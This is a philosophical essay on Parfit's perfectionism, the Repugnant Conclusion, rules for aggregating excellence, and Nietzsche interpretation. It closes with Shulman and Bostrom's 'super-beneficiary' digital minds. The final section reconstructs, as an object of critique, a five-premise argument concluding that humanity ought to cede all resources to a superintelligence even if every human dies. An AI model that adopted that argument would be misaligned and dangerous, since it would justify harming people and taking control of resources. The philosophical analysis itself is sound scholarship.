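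A ceiling is therefore the most stable basis for refusing the gamble, but Parfit rejected ceilings. Without one, a perfectionist can refuse the gamble only by ignoring small probabilities, which brings the problems of thresholds, or by turning down small chances of lesser goods, however large the amount.

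## Hard lives that contain the best things, and the weight of great suffering

Even if perfectionists can deal with risk, their view counts against world Z only if Z lacks the best things in life. But a life can contain deep love, great achievements, and so much misery that it is barely worth living.

The philosopher S. J. Beard argued in 2019 that perfectionism alone can't block the Repugnant Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek repeat the point in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, a sympathetic study of Parfit's work on population.

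### Excellent lives that are barely worth living

Z need not be drab. In 2016 Parfit also described Short-Lived Z, where lives are very brief, and Roller-Coaster Z. People in Roller-Coaster Z live as long as people in A, and the good things in their lives are just as good, but their lives also contain much that is very bad. He wrote that Roller-Coaster Z raised questions he would not discuss.

Beard's main example is the biblical Job, who has everything that makes a life go well until he loses it. (In the Bible he eventually gets it back, but Beard's example leaves this out.) If his suffering lasts long enough, it cancels almost all the value the good years had for him, and his life as a whole is barely worth living, even though it still contains everything that was excellent about those years.

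Suppose each person in A has 50 of the best things, and each person in a world of Jobs has 60, along with enough suffering to bring their welfare down to 1. The world of Jobs has more of the best things per person and, if it is also larger, more in total. Anyone who ranks worlds by how much excellence they contain, whether in total or on average, then has to prefer the world of Jobs.

If we deny that a life with any of the best things in it can be barely worth living, we must accept that there is a level of welfare below which Job's life cannot fall, however long he suffers. Near that level, more suffering hardly makes his life worse. It might then be worse for one happy person to miss a few ordinary pleasures than for a great many Jobs to suffer more. Beard finds this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree.

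Beard is more sceptical of the case from 1986 in which each person has one of the best things once, and muzak and potatoes the rest of the time. A baby may enjoy hearing Mozart but cannot yet appreciate the music, so the experience is not one of the best things in life. Learning to appreciate it takes years of experiences that are good in themselves. So a person who has any of the best things must have many other good things, and her life can be barely worth living only if it also contains bad things.

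### Two versions of the Repugnant Conclusion

Venkatesh adds Cinderella's life, which is Job's in reverse, with the misery first, and "chronically irritated" lives, which have the good and the bad at the same time. We can imagine the irritated lives by supposing that everyone in world A has a painful illness, but a harmless painkiller in the water supply removes all the pain. We then gradually lower the dose and add more people. Eventually everyone has the same friendships, art and work as people in A, but constant pain spoils so much of their enjoyment that their lives are barely worth living. Venkatesh thinks a large enough population of this kind could be better than A.

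He therefore separates two claims that most philosophers had run together:

- RC1: for any population of at least ten billion excellent lives, there is *some* larger population of lives barely worth living that would be better.
- RC2: for any such population, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better, *whatever kind of lives they are*.

If someone thinks that enough Cinderellas would be better than A, but that no number of drab lives would be, they accept RC1 and reject RC2.

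Venkatesh argues that perfectionism gives us a reason to reject RC2 but supports RC1. An *extreme* perfectionist, in his terms, thinks one population is better than another if and only if it has more or better perfectionist goods. Drab lives have none of these goods, so she rejects RC2. But she has to accept RC1, because a big enough population of chronically irritated people has everything excellent in A and more. Its best works might also be better. Venkatesh suggests that if there were a thousand times as many people with Shakespeare's gifts, they would learn from one another and write greater plays than *Hamlet*. A *moderate* perfectionist, who thinks only that such goods count in a population's favour, could still reject RC1 by arguing that the extra suffering always outweighs the extra goods.

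Parfit's answer to the Up Down Argument has the same gap. He rejected the step that puts everyone at the same low level because it eliminates the best things. Venkatesh repairs the argument by requiring this step to preserve at least as many of the best things, of at least the same quality. The step can meet this condition if the people in the final world have lives like Job's or Cinderella's. It also increases total welfare, average welfare and equality, so Parfit's perfectionism gives no reason to reject it. The repaired argument leads to RC1 but not to RC2.

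Venkatesh needs to assume only that *some* amount of misery, somewhere in an excellent life, would make it barely worth living. A critic might reply that we can't subtract Job's bad years from his good ones because welfare depends on the shape of a whole life, but the argument doesn't require that subtraction. Another critic might say that the Repugnant Conclusion compares populations "other things being equal", which rules out differences in perfectionist goods. Venkatesh answers that perfectionism would then have no bearing on the conclusion, and Parfit would have been wrong to appeal to it.

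Venkatesh thinks RC1 is easier to accept than RC2. *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* also argues that some instances of the conclusion do not seem repugnant, and infers that the conclusion is not repugnant as such. But not everyone will find trillions of Jobs easier to accept than trillions of people with muzak and potatoes, since nobody in the drab world suffers terribly, as every Job does.

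### Giving suffering a superior weight

Beard's remedy is to give bad things, such as suffering and frustration, the same special status as the best things in life. On this view, these bad things make the world worse beyond the harm they do to the people who endure them. Enough suffering outweighs any amount of ordinary welfare, but any amount of suffering can be outweighed by enough of the best things, and vice versa.

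Suppose a quiet walk adds slightly more to a woman's welfare than a mild headache takes away. She goes for the walk knowing that it will give her the headache. Her life goes slightly better and nobody else is affected, yet on Beard's view she may have made the world worse. Beard suggests that anyone in pain has a claim to relief, though perhaps a weak one if she brought the pain on herself, and that an unmet claim is a kind of injustice. Alternatively, suffering may destroy the meaning in a life, much as the best things create it. Neither explanation is very convincing for a mild headache. (Beard exempts some trivial harms, such as a single mosquito bite in an otherwise good life.)

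The remedy works better on Job. Suppose his ordinary goods add 30 units to his welfare, his share of the best things adds 40, and his suffering subtracts 69, leaving him with a welfare of 1. The suffering still outweighs the best things by 69 to 40, so his life makes the world worse, and a trillion such lives make it much worse. Barely good lives without any of the best things are not a problem either, because perfectionism already ranks any number of them below A.

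However, this assumes that a unit of suffering matters at least roughly as much to the world as a unit of the best things. If the best things counted for twice as much, they would outweigh Job's suffering by 80 to 69, and enough Jobs would be better than A. Beard answers a similar objection by suggesting that a life with a positive balance of this kind is *more* than barely worth living. But Job's life is, by stipulation, worth only 1 to him. On Beard's answer, whether a life is "barely worth living" depends partly on what it is worth to the world, which changes the conclusion Parfit set out to avoid.

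Beard's view also explains why both steps of arguments like the Up Down Argument can seem reasonable. If the added people have lives like Job's, adding them makes the world worse, so the first step fails. If they have drab lives, the second step fails, because levelling everyone down either destroys the best things or adds a great deal of suffering.

### The Ridiculous Conclusion

Parfit objected to views that give bad things more weight than good ones, specifically theories on which the value of good lives in a population has an upper limit but the badness of suffering does not. He argued that these theories imply what he called the Ridiculous Conclusion: if many people have a high quality of life, some much larger population would be worse, even though everyone in it would have a much higher quality of life.

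For example, suppose the good things in a population can never be worth more than a trillion units in total. If each person has 210 units of good things and 10 of suffering, everyone has an excellent life at level 200. But once there are more than 100 billion people, their suffering adds up to more than a trillion units, so the population is worse than nobody existing.

Beard's view has no upper limit, but it too can rank a population lower when everyone in it is better off. Beard illustrates this with two pairs of populations, all of the same size:

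| Population | Good things per person | Bad things per person | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Q | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| R | 100, none of them among the best things | 0 | 100 |
| S | 110, including some of the best things | 15 | 95 |

Everyone is better off in P than in Q, and neither population has any inequality. Yet if bad things have special weight, P may be worse. Beard replies that perfectionists can't object to this, because they have to say that S is better than R, even though everyone in S suffers and is worse off than anyone in R.

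This is a fair reply to perfectionists, but not to anyone else. A critic who thinks that P is obviously better than Q, and R obviously better than S, can reject both views.

Perfectionists can also point out that, on their view, adding a person whose life is worth living never makes the world worse, because the best things can only add to a life's value, whereas on Beard's view it sometimes does. Beard responds that perfectionism has a more troubling implication. If Job suffers for even longer, his life becomes worse than nothing for him, but it still contains the best things. If the best things matter more than any amount of welfare, it could be good to create people like him, even though their lives are bad for them. Beard's view avoids this because Job's suffering outweighs the best things in his life.

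Beard also denies that the combined view implies the Ridiculous Conclusion itself. In that conclusion, the larger population has a higher *quality of life*, which on the combined view depends partly on how much suffering a life contains. But the conclusion does follow if we state it in terms of welfare. A huge population whose members each have enormous amounts of ordinary pleasure and some suffering could be worse than a small one whose members have much less pleasure and no suffering.

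### Excellence against great suffering

In 1986 Parfit could leave great suffering out of his series, but real choices often involve it. Suppose a country can either save its last orchestra or spare a million people agony. If great music outranks any amount of welfare, and freedom from agony is part of welfare, the country does more good by saving the orchestra. Parfit rejected this Nietzschean view.

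A perfectionist could say that the best things are superior only to lesser *goods*, such as muzak, and not to the relief of suffering. They would then also have to say that no amount of muzak could make up for a million people's agony. If some amount of muzak were at least as good as sparing those people, and Mozart is better than any amount of muzak, then by transitivity Mozart would be better than sparing them.

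Many people would gladly add this. But it gives great suffering a superior weight too, and agony shades into mild discomfort just as Mozart shades into muzak, so the problem of gradual series returns. It also fails to rule out RC1. Chronically irritated people are in constant pain but need never be in agony, so a special weight for *great* suffering does not count against their lives. To exclude them, the perfectionist has to give special weight to lesser pains as well, as Beard does, and then has to accept that an enjoyable walk may make the world worse if it causes a headache.

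Another option is to rank the relief of great suffering above everything else, with the best things second and lesser goods third. Then no excellence, human or superhuman, could make up for anyone's agony. But an empty world, which contains no agony, would then be better than a future in which billions of people flourished for millions of years and one person suffered greatly. Since any realistic future contains some great suffering, this ranking is hardly easier to accept than the view that only suffering matters. If we compare gambles by their expected values, even a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of agony outweighs any gain in excellence.

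The remaining option is to allow either suffering or excellence to outweigh the other, and Parfit may have been moving towards it. Beard and Kaczmarek quote an unpublished draft in which he discusses the ancient Greeks' achievements in poetry, philosophy and mathematics, which slavery helped make possible. He writes that the Greeks ought to have abolished slavery even if this had prevented most of these achievements, but adds that we may believe history would then have been only imprecisely equally good, not better.

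Some readers will be shocked that Parfit did not think history would have been better without slavery, but Beard and Kaczmarek infer that he gave the badness of slavery a weight comparable to that of the best things. If the best things outranked everything else, losing them would have made history worse, even without slavery, and Parfit allows that it might not have. Their inference is reasonable, but the passage is weak evidence about suffering in particular, because Parfit presents the view as one that "we may" hold and is discussing injustice as well as suffering.

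Letting the two outweigh each other seems the most plausible option, because it gives weight to agony without implying that almost every possible future is bad. But if enough excellence can outweigh *any* amount of suffering, then a thousand golden ages might be worth the agony of a million people, even though a single orchestra may not be. This could hold even if the people in agony shared in none of those golden ages. A perfectionist utility monster would need more excellence to outweigh humanity's torment than to outweigh the loss of humanity's comforts, but some finite amount would still be enough.

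## How excellence adds up across lives

Anyone who thinks that enough excellence can outweigh a million people's agony needs a way to measure how much excellence a world contains. In the arguments so far, this has mostly been the sum or average of the best things in each life. But a thousand competent novelists may not add up to as much excellence as one Tolstoy, and a second Tolstoy may add less than the first.

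Here are four rules for comparing outcomes by their excellence:

- *Summing*: the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of excellence across all lives.
- *Averaging*: the better outcome is the one with more excellence per person.
- *Maximax*: the better outcome is the one whose most excellent member or members are more excellent.
- *The mere-existence rule*: what counts is which kinds of excellence exist at all, however rarely and in however few lives.

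Four imaginary societies differ in how excellence is distributed among their members. Each life has a level that measures its excellence rather than its welfare, and an artist at level 80 or above is great. The Valley has a hundred people. Three are great composers at level 100, and the rest are at level 10. The Port also has a hundred people. Its composer, painter and poet are all at level 90, and everyone else is at level 5. The Island has a hundred accomplished craftsmen, all at level 30. The Plain has ten thousand modest achievers at level 10, who sing in choirs and write decent local histories.

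| Society | Sum | Average | Best member | Great arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 1,270 | 12.7 | 100 | 1 |
| Port | 755 | 7.55 | 90 | 3 |
| Island | 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Plain | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The Plain is best on summing, the Island on averaging, the Valley on maximax and the Port on the mere-existence rule. Each society ranks above each of the others on at least one rule, so people who agree completely about how excellent every life is can still disagree about how any two of the societies compare.

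None of these rules settles how excellence compares with pleasure or pain. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, discusses several of them but doubts that any good outranks every amount of another. He thinks whatever makes pleasure good also seems to make it good enough to sometimes outweigh other goods. One can therefore accept any of the four rules without accepting Parfit's perfectionism.

### Summing small achievements

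In the *Iliad*, Achilles can die young at Troy and win lasting glory, or go home and live a long, obscure life. Suppose the glorious life contains 10,000 units of excellence, and the best thing Achilles ever does at home is tie his sandals each morning, which is worth a tenth of a unit. If we sum the excellence in each life, the life at home becomes better after 100,000 mornings, or about 274 years. Nobody lives that long, but summing implies that if Achilles could, he should go home.

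The same problem that the Drab Eternity raised for slight pleasures also arises across people. The Valley's excellence sums to 1,270, including that of its great composers. A village of 128 choristers at level 10 has more, with a sum of 1,280.

In his 1993 book on perfectionism, Hurka rejected summing because he found such conclusions even more repellent for excellence than for other values. If a million people each have a slight pleasure, each gets something worth having, but tying one's sandals is hardly an achievement, and doing it a million times brings nobody closer to doing something difficult. Much of what people admire in a great achievement is how far it exceeds what most people can do, and a sum does not measure this.

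The words people use for these goods support the same conclusion. Hurka notes in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* that "contentment" suggests a state one reaches, while "excellence" and "perfection" suggest going as far as possible. He uses this contrast to argue that a rule can suit one kind of value and not another. If you've had a good lunch, nobody has a duty to make you happier by fetching you a chocolate bar. But Hurka thinks that someone with Bach's talent, who could reach any reasonable standard with little effort, has a duty to develop that talent further.

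A defender of summing could give trivial achievements no value. This would exclude the sandals, but the choristers' singing is not trivial, and enough choristers would still outrank the Valley. To prevent that, the defender would have to give no value to anything short of greatness, which seems far too harsh a standard for a good local choir.

### Averaging, careers and below-average people

Averaging avoids these results. However many people live on the Plain, its average stays at 10, below the Valley's 12.7.

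This rule also fits some judgments about excellence within a life. Hurka mentions the common belief that a career in sport or art is better if it ends near its peak than if it continues through a long decline. Suppose a violinist plays at level 90 for ten years and at level 60 for another twenty. Her average falls from 90 to 70, so averaging implies that her career would have been better if she had retired after ten years, even though she still played well afterwards. Similarly, one might think that an artistic tradition with one brilliant century is more impressive than the same tradition followed by five centuries of imitation.

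But careers make averaging look better than it is, because the violinist can end her career without dying. If we average excellence over her whole life, and she would spend her retirement at level 20, reading novels and seeing friends, it would be better if she died on the day she stopped playing.

The standard objection to averaging across people is that it implies the world would be better if everyone except the best were removed. If the Valley's 97 other inhabitants disappeared, its average would rise from 12.7 to 100. Hurka says that only some versions of averaging imply that it is best to kill below-average people. Averaging over the people alive at a given time has this implication. If we average over everyone who ever lives, people still count after they are killed, and killing them usually lowers the average by cutting their achievements short. But this version still implies that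 it would have been better if the 97 had never been born.

In practice, great composers depend on violinists, instrument makers and farmers, so a Valley with only three inhabitants would probably produce very little music. But on this reply, the other 97 are valuable only for what they do for the composers, and their own achievements still count against the society.

Averaging also fails to capture Parfit's objection to losing the best things, as does summing. Suppose the Valley loses all its great music because its three composers fall to level 10, while its other 97 people rise from 10 to 14. The sum rises from 1,270 to 1,388 and the average from 12.7 to 13.88, so the Valley has improved on both rules.

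### Excellence with diminishing value

One option between summing and averaging is a rule on which each extra person adds value, but less than the one before. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed several such principles. He started from the idea that an increase in population matters more when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on those who already exist. Ten years later he defended a view of this type for excellence.

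One simple version multiplies the average by a number that grows more slowly as the population grows. Suppose that *N* people count as 1,000 × *N*/(*N* + 1,000). A hundred people then count as about 91, ten thousand count as about 909, and no population counts as more than 1,000. The Plain is worth about 9,091 and can never reach 10,000, however large it becomes. If the Island grew to a thousand people at level 30, it would be worth 15,000, more than a Plain of any size.

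Under this version, unlike averaging, adding people below the average level can increase a society's value, at least when the society is small. If 900 people at level 29 join the Island's original hundred, the average falls slightly, to 29.1, but the Island's value rises from about 2,727 to 14,550.

The trouble returns in large societies. A million people at level 30 are worth about 29,970 on this formula. If another million people at level 10 join them, the average falls to 20 and the value to about 19,990. In populations this large, extra people add almost nothing by their number, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the average. *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, a reply to Hurka, grants that his principle is somewhat plausible at first but argues that the compromise improves on neither of the views it combines.

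That reply concerns happy people, but diminishing value is easier to believe in for excellence, because works of art can repeat one another. If a thousand composers write fugues in much the same style, the last may add little to what the others have done. This somewhat supports diminishing value, but not the formula above, in which only the number of people matters. A sculptor who joined a society of a thousand composers would add something new, but the formula would discount her contribution as heavily as another composer's.

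### Getting there first

Hurka also examined a rule in 1993 that he called single-peak perfection, under which the first achievement of a perfectionist good counts for more than any later achievement of the same good. The rule suits some goods well. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first ascent of Everest in 1953, and none of the thousands of climbs since then could repeat that achievement. Discoveries are similar, since a student who works through a proof of Pythagoras's theorem gains real understanding but does not discover the theorem.

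Single-peak perfection is less plausible for art. Composers wrote the first operas around 1600, and few listeners would exchange *The Marriage of Figaro* for any of them. One could reply that Mozart was the first to reach a certain level in opera, but every slight advance is a first in that sense, so we would need some way to decide which advances matter. Valuing priority so highly is also odd when people work independently. If two mathematicians independently prove the same hard theorem a week apart, the second one's achievement hardly seems much smaller.

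The rule differs from maximax because a later, greater achievement does not cancel the value of an earlier one. It also differs from diminishing value, which depends on how much of something there is, not on the order in which people produced it.

### Maximax and Nietzsche

The idea that only the best people matter has an obvious source in Nietzsche. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a translation of a 2007 essay, regards it as uncontroversial that Nietzsche was a perfectionist in the broad sense. On this reading, the excellences Nietzsche valued were mainly forms of power and strength. He denied that the most perfect life is the most pleasant, since he thought that great achievements require great suffering.

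Hurka then attributes to him maximax, the view that everyone should try to make the few most perfect people as excellent as possible, and that how the rest fare does not matter in itself. Applied strictly to the Valley's single best member, maximax implies that the Valley would improve if the best composer rose from 100 to 101 while everyone else, including the other two composers, fell to zero. On a milder version, a society's value depends mainly on its best members, so large losses to others could still count.

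Hurka thinks we can understand how someone who values excellence might care most about the lives that contain the most of it, though he does not endorse maximax. But he finds no appeal in the idea that society should make its happiest members as happy as possible. This fits Parfit's view that elitism is monstrous but perfectionism is not.

Someone who accepts maximax still has to decide whether it compares whole lives or single moments. Suppose one composer writes only one work, at level 100, and another writes works at level 90 for forty years. The second composer ranks far higher if we add up each composer's works, but the first ranks higher if we compare their best moments. Hurka notes a similar rule for a single life, on which the life's value depends mainly on what the person achieves at their few best moments.

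It is doubtful that Nietzsche believed any of this. In *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, Rutherford (2018) examines three of the passages that Hurka cites. In the early essay *Schopenhauer as Educator*, Nietzsche writes that mankind must work continually at producing great individuals, and that a person's life has the highest value if she lives for the rarest and most valuable human beings. Rutherford replies that this argument depends on the idea that nature's goal is self-knowledge, and that Nietzsche later abandoned this idea. Nietzsche also tells people in the essay to promote the philosopher, the artist and the saint "within us and without us", so he does not ask anyone to ignore their own development.

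In the second passage, from *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that a healthy aristocracy accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people whom it reduces to slaves and instruments. Rutherford takes this as a description of how aristocrats see themselves, not a theory of what everybody should do. He is right about the form of the passage, but Nietzsche calls such an aristocracy good and healthy, which suggests more than neutral description.

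In a note to *On the Genealogy of Morals*, Nietzsche contrasts the wellbeing of the majority with that of the few, and mocks those who assume that the majority's matters more. Rutherford points out that one can reject this assumption without believing that the wellbeing of the few matters more. He thinks Nietzsche is trying throughout the essay to show that different kinds of people value different things.

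More generally, Rutherford objects that Hurka gives every person the same moral goal. Nietzsche held that people create values by responding to the world, and he sharply criticised moralities that tell individuals to sacrifice themselves for others. Yet on Hurka's reading, almost everyone should sacrifice themselves for the best people. Rutherford proposes instead that a "noble" person sets an ideal for her own life and measures other things by it, without expecting others to share it.

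Rutherford admits that he objects to only three passages and that others might support maximax. But if Nietzsche thought there were no values independent of people's attitudes, it is hard to see how he could have offered maximax as the correct standard for everyone. However, a ranking of outcomes need not impose duties. Robertson (2016), in *Nietzsche and Value*, also reads Nietzsche as a perfectionist, and separates claims about what is good from claims about what people have reason to do. A great symphony might be extremely valuable even if someone with no musical talent has no reason to try to write one. This distinction answers part of Rutherford's objection, but not his point about where Nietzsche thought values come from.

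Maximax, the rule of ranking outcomes only by the best thing in them, could be reasonable even if Nietzsche never held it, and it would matter a great deal if some being far exceeded every human. But it doesn't explain Parfit's objection to losing Mozart. If Bach's music is at least as great and people still play it, the best thing in the world is as good as before. Someone who thinks the world has still lost something irreplaceable must care about more than how good the best thing is.

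### Mozart's music or performances of Mozart

Parfit seemed to have something like the mere-existence rule in mind when he wrote that people care whether certain kinds of experience disappear. But each listener in his story loses a few performances, so Beta could be worse either because many separate performances are lost or because Mozart's music disappears as a kind of experience.

If every performance counted, narrow perfectionism would be very hard to believe. It would imply that an orchestra makes the world worse by cancelling one performance of the *Jupiter* Symphony, even if it gives the money to the worst-off people and they benefit enormously. Narrow perfectionism is much more plausible if it concerns the point at which nobody will ever hear Mozart again.

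Counting only kinds has a different problem. Suppose everyone in Beta has given up Mozart except one old woman, who plays one of his sonatas to herself each year. On the mere-existence rule, the world lost nothing when billions of people stopped listening, but it will lose one of the best things in life when she dies. Her playing surely doesn't matter that much more than all the performances that ended before it.

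A defender might require more than a single hearing. Understanding a Mozart sonata takes knowledge of a good deal of other music, and playing it well probably takes a teacher. So perhaps the kind survives only where there is a musical culture of a few thousand people who can perform, teach and appreciate the music. This is a more realistic account of how an art survives, but it has the same problem at a larger scale. Once the culture is large enough, further listeners add nothing, and if it shrinks below the required size, the whole loss comes at once.

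Parfit's reactions suggest that the survival of kinds was only part of his concern. Every kind survives in the version of Z where each person has one of the best things once, but he still found it hard to believe that this world would be better than A. Hurka's argument about Bach's talent also counts against treating one instance as enough, though only indirectly. It shows that we should not be satisfied with a moderate level of excellence, but someone could accept this and still think that one supreme example of each art is enough.

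It is also unclear what counts as one kind. If great music is a single kind, the Valley's three composers provide only one, and Beta loses nothing when Mozart's music disappears, because it still has Haydn's. If each composer's work is a separate kind, the Valley has three kinds of great art, the same as the Port. If each performance is a separate kind, since no two are exactly alike, then counting kinds means counting performances again. Parfit's example works best if each composer counts separately, but he also counts Venice and Verona as separate losses, and it is not obvious why a city and a composer's collected works are equally suitable units.

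One way to decide whether things belong to the same kind is to ask how much people would lose without one of them. Someone who knows all of Mozart's piano concertos would lose relatively little if one minor concerto disappeared, but a great deal if all the operas did. On this approach, things belong to the same kind to the extent that one can replace another. A new work then adds more value the less it resembles what already exists, and we don't need a list of kinds.

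This turns the mere-existence rule into a preference for variety. Hurka suggests that a society may do best when it excels in many domains, and that people may admire ancient Greece partly for this reason. He compares this idea to the view that a world with many animal species is better than one with few, even if all the species are equally valuable. He also describes two ways to account for the value of variety within a person's life. The value may belong to the collection of goods as a whole, or each good may add more when the life has had less of it relative to the others. Both accounts can be extended to societies, where they can explain why a first great painter would add more to the Valley than a fourth great composer.

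Quality has to matter as well as variety, or a world with a thousand kinds of bad art would be better than one with Mozart, Haydn and Venice. The kinds must meet some standard, as Parfit's contrast between Mozart and the bad *Bolero* showed. A preference for variety also permits trade-offs that Parfit wanted to rule out. If a new art form of equal quality replaced Mozart's music, and differed just as much from everything else, the world would be no less varied. Many people would still regret the loss of Mozart, because they value that particular music and not only the variety it adds.

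Parfit set his series in the distant future, so Mozart presumably lived in the past of every world in it. If a kind of excellence counts as existing because it existed at some time, Mozart's music exists in Beta as much as in Alpha, and nothing that happens later can change this. The same is true on single-peak perfection, since Mozart reached his peak in the eighteenth century. To treat the music's disappearance as a loss, Parfit has to care whether it remains part of people's lives. How long it remains must then matter too, so another century of Mozart has to be better than another week.

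Composing and listening may therefore need different rules. Robertson distinguishes two kinds of excellence in Nietzsche, a person's own flourishing and external achievements, such as great works of art, that are excellent in their own right. Counting kinds suits achievements like *Figaro*, which Mozart composed only once and which remains one achievement however often it is performed. But each listener has to learn to understand the opera for herself, and her understanding ends when she dies, even if the opera is still performed.

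## The argument that a superintelligence would outrank all humans

Rules for adding up excellence can disagree even about small societies of ordinary people, and they disagree far more about a being whose excellence is much greater than everyone else's. To show how hard it is to imagine Nozick's utility monster, Parfit asked readers to think of the luckiest person they knew, and then what a life would have to be like to be a million times as much worth living. In the passage, quoted in Barta's *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (2021), he compares the gap between such a life and ours with the gap between our lives at their best and those of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's "contented oysters".

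On balance, that comparison supports the idea of a perfectionist utility monster. Oysters can't imagine human lives, but human lives are still better than theirs. Parfit holds that no number of oysters could match Socrates. If some possible mind is as far above us as we are above oysters, his view suggests that no number of human beings could match that mind.

Parfit's doubt still has some force as a point about method. If we can't picture what the monster gains, we are reacting only to what its victims lose. But for the same reason, nobody can be very confident that the monster's gains would be worth the sacrifice.

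Barta replies to Parfit that a moral theory has to deal with monsters that are merely possible, and that people may one day be able to build one.

### Nine routes to a super-beneficiary

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds, which run on computer hardware, could get far more welfare out of resources than humans can. They call such a mind a *super-beneficiary* rather than a "utility monster" because "monster" is an insulting name for someone with an extraordinarily good life.

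Several of Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes require only experiences that we can imagine. One is reproduction. People could copy digital minds as fast as they could build the hardware, so a few minds might soon become an enormous population. Another is the cost of living. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

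A third route is speed. Computer chips work millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands or even millions of times faster than we do. At a million times human speed, it would have eighty million years of experience in eighty calendar years. We can imagine this by picturing one good human year and then very many more, just as Parfit thought we could easily imagine world Z. No moment of such a life has the extraordinary quality Parfit had in mind, but the Total View requires only a large enough amount of welfare.

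Two more routes involve pleasure. Boredom and satiety limit human pleasures, and designers could leave both out of a digital mind. Designers might also give it pleasures more intense than any we know. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose its chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproductive prospects nearly as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and a designed mind need not share this imbalance.

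If welfare consists in satisfied desires, a mind might have high welfare just by having a desire that is very easy to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. Giving a mind superhumanly *strong* desires is harder to make sense of, because there is no agreed way to compare the strength of two minds' desires.

A superintelligence might also outrank humans because of its size. Larger minds take more resources to build and presumably matter more. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources required, the most efficient way to produce it is to build vast numbers of tiny minds, but if it grows faster, a few giant minds are better. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if something special happened at exactly our scale, a coincidence Shulman and Bostrom find suspicious.

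They conclude that mature technology is likely to make super-beneficiaries possible, because different theories of welfare allow different routes to creating them and only one route has to succeed. They assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious. If no machine could be, the routes that depend on pleasure would fail.

### Excellence without extraordinary pleasure

The remaining argument relies on objective list theories, which hold that welfare consists of several distinct goods, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. Whether someone has these goods depends partly on an external standard, not only on how she feels. For example, being delighted with a false theory doesn't give a person knowledge.

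Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could have many of these goods to a superhuman degree. A superintelligence could understand more than any human being. They use Hurka and John Tasioulas's account of achievement, on which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate smaller plans. A digital mind that never lost attention or motivation could carry out much more elaborate plans than we can. If the value of an achievement depended on personal struggle instead, a machine that found everything easy would achieve less, unless it chose harder goals.

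A similar argument applies to virtue. A digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to do what is right, whereas every human adult has done some wrong. Anyone who agrees with Newman that the smallest sin is worse than any amount of pain should find a sinless mind extremely valuable. But if people admire virtue mainly because it is hard and requires sacrifice, a mind that never feels temptation may be less admirable than one would expect from its record.

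Shulman and Bostrom are more tentative about friendship. They suggest that it might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and that digital minds could perhaps have more and deeper friendships of this kind than we can sustain. Some readers will suspect that this list omits part of what makes a friend valuable. But the argument from excellence needs only one good that a machine could have at a level far beyond ours, so it doesn't depend on friendship.

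None of these goods requires extraordinary pleasure. A proof is no deeper because its author enjoyed finding it. According to Skelton's *Rashdall, Hastings* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall believed that a state of mind must contain some pleasure to be valuable, but he did not infer that all its value comes from the pleasure. A superintelligence could meet Rashdall's condition with the mild satisfaction a mathematician feels when work is going well.

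Objective list theorists count these goods as part of the welfare of whoever has them, so on their view a superhumanly excellent mind would also have superhuman welfare. On the impersonal reading of Parfit's perfectionism, such a mind need not have superhuman welfare, but it would still need some inner life to have these goods. A machine that composed symphonies without experiencing anything would have none of the best things in life, though its listeners might.

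The perfectionist utility monster's claim to outrank us rests on the value of what it knows and does, so it would not need a higher moral status. Its interests could count exactly as much as anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-patient* for a being whose interests count for more than ours even when they are no stronger. The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts that such a being is possible, while others deny it.

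*Humans are utility monsters*, an online essay, argues that most people already accept a monster of roughly this kind. It describes a utility monster whose more developed brain can make finer distinctions and form more abstract ideas than the minds around it. Humans have the same advantage over other animals. When engineers plan a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the losses of all the squirrels in the valley. Most people also think it would be wrong to wipe out humanity to save any number of nematodes (tiny worms), because humans are so much more intelligent and emotionally complex.

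The strength of this argument depends on why people favour human beings. If the reason is our greater intelligence, consistency seems to require us to give priority to a being that exceeds us as far as we exceed nematodes. If people favour their own species as they favour their own families, no such conclusion follows. Most people have probably never had to separate the two reasons, because no being more intelligent than us has ever competed with us. People might also think that nematodes count for little because they feel little or nothing. That reason would not apply to humans, however intelligent a machine became.

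### The argument in five premises

Neither Parfit nor Shulman and Bostrom set out a complete argument that a superintelligence's excellence would justify sacrificing humanity. The following reconstruction combines Parfit's claim about the best things in life with the possibility of minds far better than ours:

1. The highest human excellences are superior to lesser goods, so that enough of them is better than any amount of comfort or mild pleasure.
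2. The highest excellences of a superintelligence would be superior to the highest human excellences in the same way.
3. A single superintelligence could have enough of this higher excellence to outrank any number of human beings.
4. The superintelligence and human beings would compete for the same resources, so that preserving humanity would reduce the higher excellence.
5. We ought to bring about the better outcome.

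It follows that we ought to let the superintelligence have everything, even if every human being dies as a result.

Parfit's narrow perfectionism doesn't by itself imply the claims about superiority. Suppose one world has Mozart's music but no superintelligence, and another has a superintelligence but no Mozart. Moving from either world to the other loses one of the best things. If every such loss made the outcome worse, each world would be worse than the other, which is impossible. So Parfit's claim must apply only when nothing of comparable excellence replaces what is lost. His own examples meet this condition, because the people in them lose Mozart and gain more of the lesser goods. To apply the claim to a superintelligence, we have to know how its excellence compares with ours.

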